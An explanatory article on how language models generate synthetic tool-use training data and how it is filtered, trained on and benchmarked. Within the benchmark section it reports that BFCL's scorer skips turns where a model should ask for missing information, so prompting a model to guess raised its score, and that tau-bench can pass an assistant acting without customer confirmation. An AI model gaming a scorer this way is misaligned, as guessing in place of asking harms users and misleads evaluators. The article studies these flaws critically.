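# Synthetic training data for tool use: how models generate reasoning traces and function calls, and the risks of training on them

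## What a tool-use training example contains and why models are used to write it

Tool use, or function calling, is the ability of a large language model to operate other software, such as a search engine, a shop's order database or a flight-booking system, by writing requests in a format the software can read. Each program the model can call by name is a tool. Reading ordinary text gives a model little practice at calling tools, so developers train it further on worked examples. Other models now write a large part of these examples, which are usually called synthetic data, meaning training examples that come from a model or a program rather than from records of what people did.

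### One example, piece by piece

A complete example is a trajectory, the full record of one task from the user's request to the final answer. The example below is a customer service task set in the simulated shop from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has a database of orders and tools for changing them. The customer, order and tool come from that shop, but the wording of the schema, request, reasoning and reply is invented for illustration.

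The example opens with the schemas of the available tools. A schema is a formal description of a tool: its name, its purpose, its parameters and their types, and which of them the caller must fill in. For a tool that returns goods it could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "return_delivered_order_items",
  "description": "Open a return. The customer must confirm first.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
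    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "item_ids": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}},
      "payment_method_id": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "item_ids", "payment_method_id"]
  }
}
```

The user's request comes next. Mei Davis asks to return the blue water bottle from order #W2890441, with the refund to her credit card, and says she is sure. Her message lacks two of the three values that the tool requires, because customers do not know item numbers or the shop's internal code for their card. The assistant therefore first calls a look-up tool, and the database returns the order: status delivered, one water bottle, item 2366567022, price $54.04, and the code of the card that paid for it.

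Before the second call the assistant writes a reasoning trace, the text in which a model works out what to do. Here it might run: "The order's status is delivered, so the policy allows a return. The bottle is item 2366567022. She has confirmed and wants the money on her card. I have every required value." The function call follows, as structured text in JSON, a common format for data:

```json
{
  "name": "return_delivered_order_items",
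  "arguments": {
    "item_ids": ["2366567022"],
    "payment_method_id": "credit_card_1061405",
    "order_id": "#W2890441"
  }
}
```

A program around the model, not the model itself, reads the JSON, runs the matching function on the database and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Here the tool result is the order with its status changed to "return requested", and the model's final answer to the customer is that the return is open and $54.04 will go back to her card.

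*The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a trajectory as a series of steps that ends with a final answer. Each step pairs an action (a tool and its arguments) with the feedback from running it. Mei Davis's return has two such steps, the look-up and the return itself. Running a call can also change the state of the world, so a wrong call can do more harm than a wrong sentence.

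That definition has no separate place for the reasoning trace. Reasoning between calls goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which had a model alternate between a thought, an action and an observation (the tool's result), a format that has stayed in use. *ReAct* treats a thought as a kind of action that doesn't change the outside world and so produces no observation. Its tools were three Wikipedia commands, which let the model search for a page, look up a string in it, and finish with an answer. With Google's PaLM-540B, a large model at the time, adding thoughts modestly raised accuracy, from 58.9% to 60.9% at checking factual claims and from 25.7% to 27.4% on questions that need several articles.

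### How training uses the example

Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which a model learns to reproduce given outputs. The training program turns the trajectory into one long sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) $x_1,\dots,x_n$. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the earlier ones, and training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss

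$$L(\theta)=-\frac{\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{t} m_t}.$$

The mask $m_t$ equals 1 for the text the assistant writes (the reasoning, the calls and the final answer) and 0 for the schemas, the user's messages and the tool results. The model still receives the masked text as context, but it is not trained to produce it.

The item number in the example appears first in the order record, where the mask is 0, and again in the call, where the mask is 1. The model is therefore trained to copy the number from a record, but not to guess what number a database holds. Without the mask it would be trained to do both, and a model trained to write tool results may invent one when it should stop and wait for the real one. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) had already set the weight of the prompt in the loss to zero. The ReAct experiments instead trained their smaller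 models to reproduce entire trajectories, including observations.

The loss measures only how well the model's predictions match the example. A token the model gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one it gives 0.01 adds about 4.6, whether or not the token is correct. If the example contains the wrong item number, training pushes the model towards that number just as hard as it would towards the right one. Every unmasked token also has equal weight, even though the few that determine which item is sent back may be a small share of an example with a long reasoning trace. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on who writes and checks the examples.

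### Why people write so few of them

Ordinary web text is a poor source of tool-use examples. It has plenty of documentation and finished answers, but sequences of call, result and next call mostly occur inside companies' private systems. Chat logs don't help much either, since a conversation with an assistant that had no tools contains no calls. *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) notes that one can mine usage logs for established public tools, but a new or private tool has none. The paper is about test scenarios, but the same shortage applies to training examples.

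Writing trajectories by hand is slow. For the simulated shop, the τ-bench team wrote each customer's instructions, ran a model on them, read the result, and revised the instructions until only one outcome was possible. They ran each retail task more than 40 times to check it, and produced 165 tasks across two domains. Even reading finished trajectories takes a long time. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts judge 496 of them, which took 89 hours, or nearly 11 minutes each. At that pace, reviewing all 1.5 million trajectories in Toucan, a 2025 dataset, once would take about 270,000 hours.

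ReAct worked around this obstacle in 2022 with a method that has since become standard. It used PaLM-540B to generate trajectories, kept 3,000 that ended in the correct answer, and fine-tuned versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters on them. On the multi-article questions, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat the prompted 62-billion-parameter model under every prompting method tested.

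In that experiment, the large PaLM was the teacher, which generates the data, and the smaller ones were students, which train on it. A checker, which can be a program, a person or another model, selects the data to keep. Here, the check compared each answer with a known one, which let some bad reasoning through. When the team read 50 of the large model's trajectories that reached the right answer, 6% contained invented facts or reasoning.

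What can go wrong depends on how the teacher model relates to the student. A stronger teacher can demonstrate things the student could not have produced, and training on its outputs is called distillation. The student picks up the teacher's mistakes and habits along with its skill. It also learns from situations the teacher got into. In *SENTINEL*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe this as the basic weakness of imitation, because a student that makes a mistake its teacher would have avoided lands in a state the data never covered.

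A peer model, with about the same ability as the student, has less to teach, but its errors may differ from the student's and so be easier to catch. If the two models learned from similar text, they may share the same weaknesses. When the student writes its own training examples, they closely fit its abilities, but outside information enters only through the checker. Any error the checker misses becomes more likely in the next round, and over repeated rounds, things the model rarely writes may disappear from the data.

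### The two benchmarks

Researchers judge most of this data by training a model on it and testing the model on two benchmarks. The first is *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). For single requests, a program parses the model's output into a syntax tree and matches the function's name, parameters and values against accepted answers. This method does not need to run any tools, so it extends to thousands of functions. In multi-turn tasks, the calls run on simulated systems such as a file directory, and the scorer compares the resulting state and what the calls returned with a reference.

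Another part tests irrelevance detection, where none of the available tools fit the request and the model should not call any. Models fail here when a tool merely looks related. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), for example, a model that had to find out about traffic laws in Texas called a tool for searching lawsuits. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) notes that a model that never responds can do well on this part by accident.

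Version 4 is the current one, and papers from October and November 2026 report it. It adds web search and memory tasks, which together make up the "agentic" part, and EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the test, gives that part 40% of the overall score. Multi-turn tasks count for 30%. Single calls on functions that experts curated, single calls on functions that users contributed, and irrelevance detection count for 10% each. Results for a model of IBM's Granite family in *TOUMAII* (2026) show what these weights do. The model scored 87.04, 76.54 and 75.97 on the three small parts, 23.00 on multi-turn tasks, and an average of 17.28 on the agentic ones:

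$$0.1\,(87.04+76.54+75.97)+0.3\,(23.00)+0.4\,(17.28)\approx 37.8.$$

A model can thus be good at writing single calls and still have a low total.

In 400 of the 800 items in the benchmark's multi-turn part, one turn lacks a value or a tool that the task needs, and the model should ask for it. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that the scorer skips that turn. When Liu and Han added one line telling OpenAI's gpt-5.4 to act without asking, its score on the items with a missing value rose from 31.5% to 45.0%, with no detectable change in its ability to tell complete requests from incomplete ones. Training data that teaches a student model to guess could raise the score in the same way.

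τ-bench, the second benchmark, tests whole conversations. A language model plays the customer from hidden instructions, and the assistant has to follow a written policy while it reads and changes the database. At the end a program checks whether the database matches the one correct outcome and whether the assistant's messages contained the necessary information. Both must hold for the task to count. In the original version of Mei Davis's task she also wants to know how much money each of two options would save her, so a correct return with one of the two sums missing scores zero. On the other hand, an assistant that made the return without her confirmation would break the policy and could still pass, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

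τ-bench introduced pass^k, a measure of reliability defined as the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed. If $c$ of $n$ trials of a task succeeded, the estimate is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With six successes in eight trials, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, while the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is 96%. In 2024, OpenAI's gpt-4o solved about 61% of the benchmark's retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

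The benchmark has had several successors. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated customer tools as well, on a mock phone, and the assistant must talk the customer through steps such as turning off airplane mode. Sierra, the company behind the series, published the current release of the conversation test, *τ³-Bench*, in March 2026. It adds voice calls and a banking domain with 698 documents to search, and corrects tasks in the older domains. The best model solved about 25% of the banking tasks at release, and by May the best score had risen to 37.4%, according to Barres. The newest benchmark in the series, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), has a model build the customer-service agent from a company's records. The best result is 23.9%, compared with 82.2% for agents that experts designed.

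Small differences on either benchmark deserve caution. Experts in the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of 496 trajectories from four benchmarks, including BFCL version 4 and τ²-bench. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reports that τ-bench still contains unsolvable tasks after its revisions.

### From 175 seed tasks to millions of examples

The methods used to build these datasets descend from Self-Instruct, which did not involve tools. Wang and colleagues wrote 175 tasks by hand and had GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, write new ones. Each prompt showed it eight sample tasks, six written by people and two from its own earlier output. A filter removed any instruction that overlapped too closely with an existing one. The team then trained GPT-3 on the resulting 52,445 instructions, which came with 82,439 worked instances. Only 54% of the 200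 instances that one team member inspected were valid in every part. Even so, GPT-3's score on unseen tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9, almost level with a version that OpenAI had trained on human-written data. Much of that gain came from learning to follow instructions at all, and a partly correct answer can still be a useful example of that. Small errors matter more in function calls, where one wrong digit in an order number can retrieve someone else's order.

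The practice of using models to write training data spread to tool use in 2023. In Toolformer, a model added calls to its own training text. ToolAlpaca generated demonstrations from descriptions of tools, and ToolBench drew on a large collection of real web services. APIGen (2024) emphasized checking the generated calls by running them. Its successor, APIGen-MT (2025), generated multi-turn conversations, and Toucan recorded 1.5 million trajectories from live tool servers. The methods became more varied in 2026. GEM mines trajectories from existing text, Agent World Model generates whole environments for a model to practise in, and SENTINEL writes new tasks based on the student model's failures.

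Size alone no longer distinguishes a dataset. *TOUMAII*, from November 2026, offers 4.5 million pairs, each with a better and a worse response to the same request. In its evaluation, the Granite model was trained on eight different slices of 50,000 examples, and after each one its overall Berkeley score was between 35.6 and 37.6, below the original 37.8. The slices were a small fraction of their sources and most of the drops were slight, but training on many well-formed examples did not improve this model's tool use.

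## A model labelling its own training data

When a model trains on its own output, the results depend on the check that selects the good attempts. The first such systems used web pages and answer keys that people had already written for this check. Later systems run code instead, and in some of them the model also writes the tasks.

### Toolformer's loss filter

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses ordinary web text to judge tool calls. If a page gives the length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometers, a tool call that returns the length just before that number makes the number easier to predict. A call that helps in this way is probably useful, and nobody has to label it.

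The model was GPT-J, with 6.7 billion parameters. It had a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search engine, a calculator, a calendar and a translation system. For each tool, the method goes through a document $x_1,\dots,x_n$ in four steps:

1. **Sample positions.** A prompt with a few demonstrations asks the model to add calls to the document. The program reads off the probability that the model would open a call at each position $i$, and keeps the likeliest positions above a threshold.
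2. **Sample calls.** The model writes several candidate calls for each of these positions.
3. **Execute.** The program runs every candidate and stores the result as text.
4. **Filter.** The program measures whether the call and its result help the model predict what comes next in the document.

The filter uses a weighted version of the ordinary training loss:

$$L_i(z)=-\sum_{j\ge i} w_{j-i}\,\log p(x_j\mid z,\,x_{1:j-1}).$$

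Here $z$ is whatever the program puts in front of the document. The weights $w$ fall from 1/3 for the first token after the position to 1/15 for the fifth, and are zero after that, so a call has to help almost at once. The filter then compares two losses:

$$L_i^+=L_i(\text{call with result}),\qquad L_i^-=\min\{L_i(\text{nothing}),\;L_i(\text{call without result})\}.$$

It keeps the call if $L_i^- - L_i^+\ge\tau$.

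Suppose the loss is 2.9 with no call, 2.7 with the call but no result, and 1.4 with both. Then $L_i^-$ is 2.7 and the gain is 1.3, so the call is kept at $\tau=1$ but not at $\tau=2$. A gain of 1.3 means that the next few tokens became about 3.7 times as probable on (geometric) average. $L_i^-$ is the smaller of the first two losses because the wording of a call can give away part of the answer. In this example the call alone lowered the loss by 0.2, and the gain excludes that reduction.

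A stricter threshold thins the data quickly:

| Tool | Examples at τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia search | 207,241 | 60,974 | 13,944 |
| Calendar | 61,811 | 20,587 | 3,007 |
| Question answering | 51,987 | 18,526 | 5,135 |
| Calculator | 3,680 | 994 | 138 |
| Translation | 3,156 | 1,034 | 229 |

The team had to process more than a million documents to find a few thousand useful calculator calls. It set the threshold for each tool separately so that enough examples remained.

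The score is only a rough guide to usefulness. For the line "Catch this fast train to success!", the model searched Wikipedia for "Fast train success" and got a passage about a 1971 pop single. The call scored 0.92 even though the passage was no help to a reader, while a sensible translation of a page heading scored only 0.70. The filter also favours results that agree with the page, so a tool that correctly contradicted a mistaken page would tend to score badly.

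The team inserted the surviving calls into the documents and fine-tuned GPT-J on the result. It then tested the model on LAMA, a set of short factual statements with the last word missing. Accuracy on the test's three parts rose from 17.8% to 33.8%, from 4.9% to 11.5% and from 31.9% to 53.5%. GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger, scored 26.8%, 7.0% and 39.8%. Some of the gain came from the further training itself, since the same model with its calls switched off scored 22.1%, 6.3% and 34.9%.

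Toolformer sent 98.1% of these statements to the question-answering system, a language model that could look things up. GPT-J had learned when and how to call this system, which supplied the facts. The high call rate was partly due to the test set-up, which started a call whenever the opening marker was among the ten most likely next tokens. Under ordinary decoding, the model called a tool for only 40.3% of the statements in the third part, and its accuracy on that part was 47.8%.

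The method samples each call independently, so its data contain no examples of one tool's result feeding the next call. It could not have produced Mei Davis's return, where the look-up supplies the item number. The filter is also unsuitable for tools that change things, because whether a page becomes easier to predict doesn't indicate whether a shop should refund an order.

### Keeping the attempts that succeed

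Tasks with several dependent steps need a check on the outcome. In rejection sampling, a model attempts each task several times, a checker keeps the attempts that pass, and a model trains on those. In ReAct, a large model generated the attempts and smaller models trained on them. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turned the procedure into a loop in which a model trained on its own attempts. It trained the model to reason rather than to use tools, but developers of tool-using agents later adopted the same loop.

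Researchers prompted GPT-J with about ten worked examples and had it write reasoning and an answer for every question in a training set. A program kept the responses whose answer matched the correct one. The researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-J on these responses, used the new model to write the next round's responses, and repeated this until accuracy stopped rising. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five choices per question, accuracy rose from 36.6% with prompting alone to 68.8%. Fine-tuning GPT-J on the answers without reasoning gave 60.0%.

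Failed questions contribute nothing to this loop, so it stalls once the model stops solving new ones. STaR addresses this with a step called rationalization, which shows the model the correct answer as a hint, asks for reasoning that leads there, and deletes the hint before training. This raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times the size. Rationalization hardly helped on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The final model solved 10.7%, up from 3.1%, after training on only 28.7% of the available problems, with 0.5% coming from rationalization.

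Matching the answer is also a weak test of the reasoning, since a random guess among five choices is right a fifth of the time. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly to collect more correct answers, more of those answers came from bad reasoning and the resulting models were worse.

Training agents on their own trajectories has had uneven results. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 2,438 programming tasks from real projects, each with tests that decide whether a fix works. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 491 successful trajectories from stronger models raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, from 7.0% to 20.6%. The team then sampled six more trajectories per task from the improved model and trained it on those, which did not help. In a second set-up, where a fixed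 workflow guided the agent, training on its own successes helped, but the 32-billion-parameter model gained little. In *S3Gym*, a benchmark that has models learn from playing games, Shi, Tao and colleagues (August 2026) still found training on self-generated trajectories unstable.

One problem with plain rejection sampling is that it discards the good steps in failed trajectories along with the bad. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a manual review of 20 software trajectories, which found that at most 24% of the steps in the failed ones were mistakes. Its method keeps the failed trajectories and trains only on their valid steps, which requires judging every step, not just the outcome.

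### Why easy tasks crowd out hard ones

If a model solves a task with probability $p$ and makes $n$ attempts, rejection sampling keeps $np$ examples on average. With eight attempts, a task the model solves 90% of the time yields 7.2 examples, and one it solves 5% of the time yields 0.4. In a set with equal numbers of both, about 95% of the training examples would come from the easy tasks. The chance that a hard task yields no examples is $0.95^8$, or 66%. Repeating the cycle of sampling and training can make this worse, because the model trains mostly on tasks it already does well. This is one cause of model collapse, the loss of rare cases over repeated rounds.

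*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the bias against hard problems in MetaMathQA, a widely used set of model-written solutions to math problems. Problems at the hardest level were the largest group in the original set, but rejection sampling had found no correct solution for 51.1% of them, and they accounted for only 10.5% of the solutions in the dataset.

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of examples from any one task, as Pan and colleagues did when they drew 30 attempts per task. With a cap of two in the example above, the easy task contributes two examples and the hard one still contributes about 0.4. This lowers the easy share from 95% to about 84% by removing surplus easy examples, but it doesn't add any hard ones.

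To collect four successes, a model needs four to five attempts on the easy task and 80 on the hard one. Tong and colleagues tried two ways of collecting solutions. One sampled until every problem had 40 correct solutions, and the other collected more for harder problems, up to 192 for the hardest. Both limited the number of attempts.

They compared datasets of the same size, about 590,000 examples. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the version that favored hard problems raised average accuracy on six math tests from 35.2% to 39.7%. They had used the training problems that come with two of these tests. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 46.6% on the harder one and fell slightly, from 81.7% to 81.1%, on the easier one. With 70 billion parameters, the average gain was only 0.8 points. The sampling produced about 150 million raw solutions and took 160 days on a single A100, a data-center chip.

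Newer methods try to give more attempts to the tasks that need them. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives every problem a few attempts and returns to the difficult ones with more, for example 2, then 10, then 100. After all three rounds, a task with a 5% success rate has only about a 0.3% chance of still having no solution. *EvoCUA* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer's screen, moves attempts from tasks the agent solves easily to those where its results vary. Neither approach can help with tasks the model never solves, or with tasks so badly written that they are impossible.

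### Models that invent their own tasks

All of these methods need a supply of tasks with reliable checks. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had the model write both the tasks and the checks. Llama 3.1 8B first acted as a challenger, which tried out the tools and then proposed tasks, and then as an executor, which attempted them.

Each proposal had four parts: an instruction, a program to verify the result, an example solution and three examples of failure. Everything except the instruction was code, so a computer could test the proposal by running it. The verifier had to accept the solution and reject all three failures. In a retail environment built on τ-bench, 47.7% of proposals had a verifier that ran, 9.5% had a solution that passed it, and 5.2% met every condition. At that rate, 800 usable tasks require roughly 15,000 proposals.

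The team read 50 attempts for each version of the filter. Requiring a working solution removed many impossible tasks but let through more verifiers that were too lenient, some of which passed an agent that had done nothing. The failure examples eliminated these false passes in the sample. Many tasks still left out information the executor needed. For example, one instruction was to return "one of my latest orders" but didn't specify which.

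Training used 800 tasks and 12,000 attempts, and only successful attempts counted. Average success on existing tests in four environments rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. About 60% of that gain came from web browsing, where success rose from 16.2% to 44.9%. In τ-bench retail, it rose only from 8.9% to 13.0%. A wider range of tasks helped more than extra attempts at the same ones. In a separate comparison on calculation problems, additional attempts steadily improved test results with 800 tasks but slightly hurt them with 200.

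*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had the model invent the tools too. It took two copies of a small model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and trained them in turn by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that score well. One copy, the generator, wrote a set of tool schemas, a request and the correct call. The other, the solver, had to produce that call. Simple rules checked that the call used a listed tool, filled every required parameter and contained only values that appeared in the request.

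The generator also received a reward for difficulty, which was highest when the solver succeeded in two to six of eight attempts. It received none of that reward if every attempt failed, on the assumption that the task was probably faulty. In each of three rounds, the generator wrote 10,000 candidates, and filtering cut them to 2,000. The solver's average on five tool-use tests rose from 24.85% to 47.84%, slightly above the 46.06% that the same model reached when trained on the best of four existing datasets. The solver reached 43.54% without the difficulty reward and 41.65% when the generator was not trained. When both roles shared one set of parameters, the result was 30.42%.

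*SCOPE* (2026) applies a similar band to open-ended tasks, keeping those on which the solver's mean score over four attempts is between 0.2 and 0.8. Such bands prevent easy tasks from dominating, but they also exclude sound tasks that are hard. On the task with a 5% success rate, the solver would fail all eight of Tool-R0's attempts two times out of three, making the task look faulty. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) raises a different objection: filters choose among finished tasks without guiding the model that writes them. Without guidance, that model often starts writing ill-posed tasks or repeating the same few templates.

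A proposer that has to carry out its own task is less likely to propose an impossible one. In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu, Belli and colleagues (October 2026) trained a proposer that explores an environment, states a task, completes it and then describes what it did. The program saves the state the proposer reached, and a solver succeeds by reaching a matching state. Saved intermediate states allow partial credit, so the solver can still learn from a failed attempt.

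On AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, this method raised a 30-billion-parameter model from 25.15% to 59.67%. The paper's version of the Self-Challenging method reached 51.93%, and training on human-written tasks reached 62.65%. The gap was wider for a smaller model in a simulated household, which reached 85.07% with this method and 95.71% with human-written tasks. A saved state proves that the outcome is possible, but not that the written description matches it. If the proposer returned one item and described another, a solver that followed the description would fail the check.

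### What enters from outside

Rejection sampling cannot add behavior that the model never produces. If $p(y)$ is the probability that the model writes attempt $y$ at a given task, the kept attempts follow

$$q(y)=\frac{p(y)\,\mathbf{1}[y\text{ passes}]}{\sum_{y'}p(y')\,\mathbf{1}[y'\text{ passes}]}.$$

The check sets some probabilities to zero and scales up the rest. A pass provides more information when it is less likely. On a task with a 5% success rate, a pass carries $\log_2(1/0.05)$, or about 4.3 bits of information, compared with about 0.15 bits on a task with a 90% rate. The model therefore has least to learn from the easy tasks, which make up most of the dataset.

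Tool results are the other source of new information, since a database or search engine returns facts the model could not have known. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a search agent that invents its own questions, using a real search engine to supply material for both the questions and the answers.

Two comparisons suggest that this outside contact matters. Zhou and colleagues also tested an earlier method in which the same Llama model proposed tasks without exploring and judged the attempts itself. The model's average rose only from 12.0% to 12.9%. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a proposer wrote tasks without acting, and attempts were checked against the solver's most common end state. This setup reached 29.46% on AppWorld. Letting the proposer act raised that to 45.83%, even before partial credit. Both comparisons change the tasks and the check together, so neither shows which mattered more.

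In programming, running tests provides a check from outside the model. In *Socratic-SWE*, Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had a 9-billion-parameter model write repair tasks aimed at weaknesses seen in its past attempts. A task entered training only if it had at least one valid solution and its tests ran reliably and distinguished broken code from repaired code. After three rounds, the model solved 50.40% of SWE-bench Verified, 7.8 points more than before training and 3.4 points more than with SSR, an earlier self-play method. The model also had outside help from a larger model, which summarized the past attempts, and from a trusted set of outside tasks, which guided the choice of new ones.

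Tool-R0 seems to be the exception, because it runs no tools and takes its correct answers from a copy of the model it trains. The main outside inputs are the rules and the list of subjects to cover. A call that swapped the departure and return dates of a flight would satisfy all three rules, since both dates appear in the request. The gains probably reflect skills that the model already had but used unreliably. They were much smaller for a stronger starting model, at 4.5 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 compared with 23 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. When Acikgoz and colleagues extended training to five rounds, the smaller models typically peaked around the third and then leveled off or declined, while the 3-billion-parameter model was still improving.

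## Producing the tools and the user requests

A teacher model needs a set of tools and a user request before it can write a trajectory. In Tool-R0, a small model invented both. Most larger datasets take the tools, the facts behind the requests, or both from outside the model.

### Collected, invented and live tools

In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) built ToolBench, an early large dataset for tool use, from real services on RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers offer access to programs for sports, weather, finance and much else. They crawled the site and found 53,190 tools. Many returned errors or were no longer maintained, so the team kept 16,464. For each tool, they stored the description, parameters, sample code and an example of its output. Such tools return real data, but their results change over time and their owners can withdraw them.

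In *ToolACE*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) combined real tools with ones that a model invented, for a total of 26,507 in 390 domains. The model first lists the functions described in manuals, user guides and tutorials. These form a tree that branches from a broad domain, such as entertainment, into increasingly narrow functions. The method samples part of the tree for each new tool, so that different tools do different things. The model then writes a schema based on an existing tool and varies it by adding parameters or constraints or changing the value types. Invented tools can cover any subject and be as complicated as the developer likes, but they have no working code, so another model has to make up what they return.

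A newer source of tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. It lets a program, called a server, offer its tools to any model in the same format. In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,000 servers from a public registry, of which roughly 900 offered any tools. They kept the 240 servers, with 993 tools in total, that need no login, store nothing between calls, have clear schemas and do something useful. These conditions make the tools easier to run at scale, but they exclude most software that acts on a user's behalf. The tool that returned Mei Davis's water bottle would be excluded because it changes the order record that the next call reads.

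A model can also write the program behind an invented tool. For *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026), Apple researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write 64 apps with 10,472 functions that read and change a database.

### Writing the request first

ToolBench first sampled some tools, then had the 2023 version of ChatGPT write requests for them, and then had a model try to fulfil each request. Each prompt to ChatGPT contained the sampled tools' documentation and three example requests, drawn from a set written by experts (12 for requests to one service and 36 for requests to several). ChatGPT returned new requests, each with the tools it listed as relevant. A filter removed a request if its list included a tool outside the sample.

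Random sampling fails when a request should involve several services, because unrelated services, such as a weather service and a football database, rarely fit in the same request. Qin and colleagues instead picked two to five services from the same marketplace category or collection, and at most three tools from each. They produced about 197,000 requests, of which 87,413 concerned a single service. ChatGPT then searched for a solution to each request, and 126,486 requests (64%) remained, each paired with a solution.

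To see why so many requests fail, suppose the sampled tool is a "whois" look-up, which returns the registration record of an internet domain. A model that has seen only the schema might write, "Which company was online first, Amazon or Netflix, and what did each pay for its domain?" The request sounds natural, but the registration record has no prices, so the tool can't answer the second half. The first half is answerable, but the dataset doesn't contain the answer yet. The solving model has to find it, and if it looks up the wrong domain, there is no recorded answer to check its result against.

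The tools listed as relevant to a request are not the only correct choices. When Qin and colleagues gave their trained model tools retrieved by a search program, it passed 67.3% of the test requests, compared with 66.7% when it received the tools each request had been written for. They explain that other tools in the collection could often do the same job, sometimes better.

### Running the calls first

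Firefly runs the tools first and then writes a request that their results can answer. In one of its published examples, a model ran the whois tool on amazon.com and netflix.com, and the records showed that they were registered in 1994 and 1997. A model then wrote a request asking which domain was registered first and how many years lay between them. It stored the answer in separate fields: amazon.com, 1994, 1997, and 3.

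The answer therefore exists before anyone attempts the task, and a program can compare a later attempt with it field by field. The request is also possible to fulfil, because the calls that fulfil it have already run. Running the calls first guarantees the raw facts, but a model can still draw wrong conclusions from them. Here, the tool returned the years, and a model filled in two of the fields by working out which came first and by how much.

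Such mistakes were common. Lu and colleagues had people examine 50 tasks that a model judge had accepted. In 80% of them, the tool results supported every field of the recorded answer, and 78% also had a clear request with only one defensible answer. Because the sample was small, the true share of supported answers could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. Some of the failures may be harmless, since the audit also rejected fields that only repeated a value from the call. Still, the result doesn't fit the paper's statement that every label is "correct by construction".

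Working backward from calls to a task requires a way to choose which calls to run. In an early trial of Firefly, a model picked tools at random from the whole collection, the output of one call was never usable in the next, and nearly all the resulting tasks were single look-ups. The team then had a model judge, for each pair of tools, whether the output of one could serve as input to the other, which produced a graph with about 83,000 links. A model explores this graph, starting at a tool with at least two strong links and choosing at each step from a random selection of linked tools. It can run several calls in parallel, feed one result into the next call, or combine earlier results. Afterwards, a model picks some of the calls and writes a task around them.

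The 9,749 explorations produced 9,275 candidate tasks, of which 5,144 passed the model judge. The accepted tasks need three calls on average, and 38.5% involve more than one server. The process cost about $47,000, or $9 per accepted task. *Trajectory2Task* (2026) also turns trajectories into tasks, but according to Lu and colleagues it works with small or fixed sets of tools, where a developer can list the possible chains or restrict them by hand.

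A known answer can also go out of date, as a weather forecast does within a day. Firefly therefore saves every result from the exploration and replays it during training and testing. The student gets an error message if its call differs too much from the saved ones, as 34.7% of calls did in the team's evaluations. Most of these calls were probably mistakes, but a student that solves the task in a different valid way may also get an error.

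*DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) alternates between calling tools and writing questions. Each round begins with a specific subject, such as the cancer drug erlotinib, and a random set of 15 to 50 real tools. A model makes at most six calls and writes a question that the results answer. That question guides the next calls, and after three rounds the final question draws on everything the model has found. The method supplies a specific subject because models that choose their own tend to return to the same general topics.

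There is little direct evidence on which direction trains better models. Lu and colleagues compared Firefly with Toucan, a dataset built by writing requests first and then solving them on live MCP servers. On τ²-bench, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on Firefly gained 10.4 points on average, while three models trained on Toucan gained between 1.7 and 6.0. But the Firefly model started from a newer base model and was trained with reinforcement learning, so the direction of generation may explain only part of the difference.

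### What the backward direction costs in phrasing

Firefly's request gives the exact names of both domains and asks only for what the tool returned. A person would more likely ask whether Amazon's website is older than Netflix's. That request gives the student better practice because the student has to work out which domains to look up. But it also makes the recorded answer a less reliable reference, since a student that looked up amazon.co.uk would not be clearly wrong.

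*Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues at IBM, 2026) measures the harm from stilted requests. In its method, a model writes a chain of calls without running them. One chain looks up a film's showtimes and then books a ticket for the first showing. A stilted request would spell out both steps, telling the assistant to check the showtimes and then book. A moviegoer would just ask for a ticket, and the assistant would have to work out that it needs the showtimes first.

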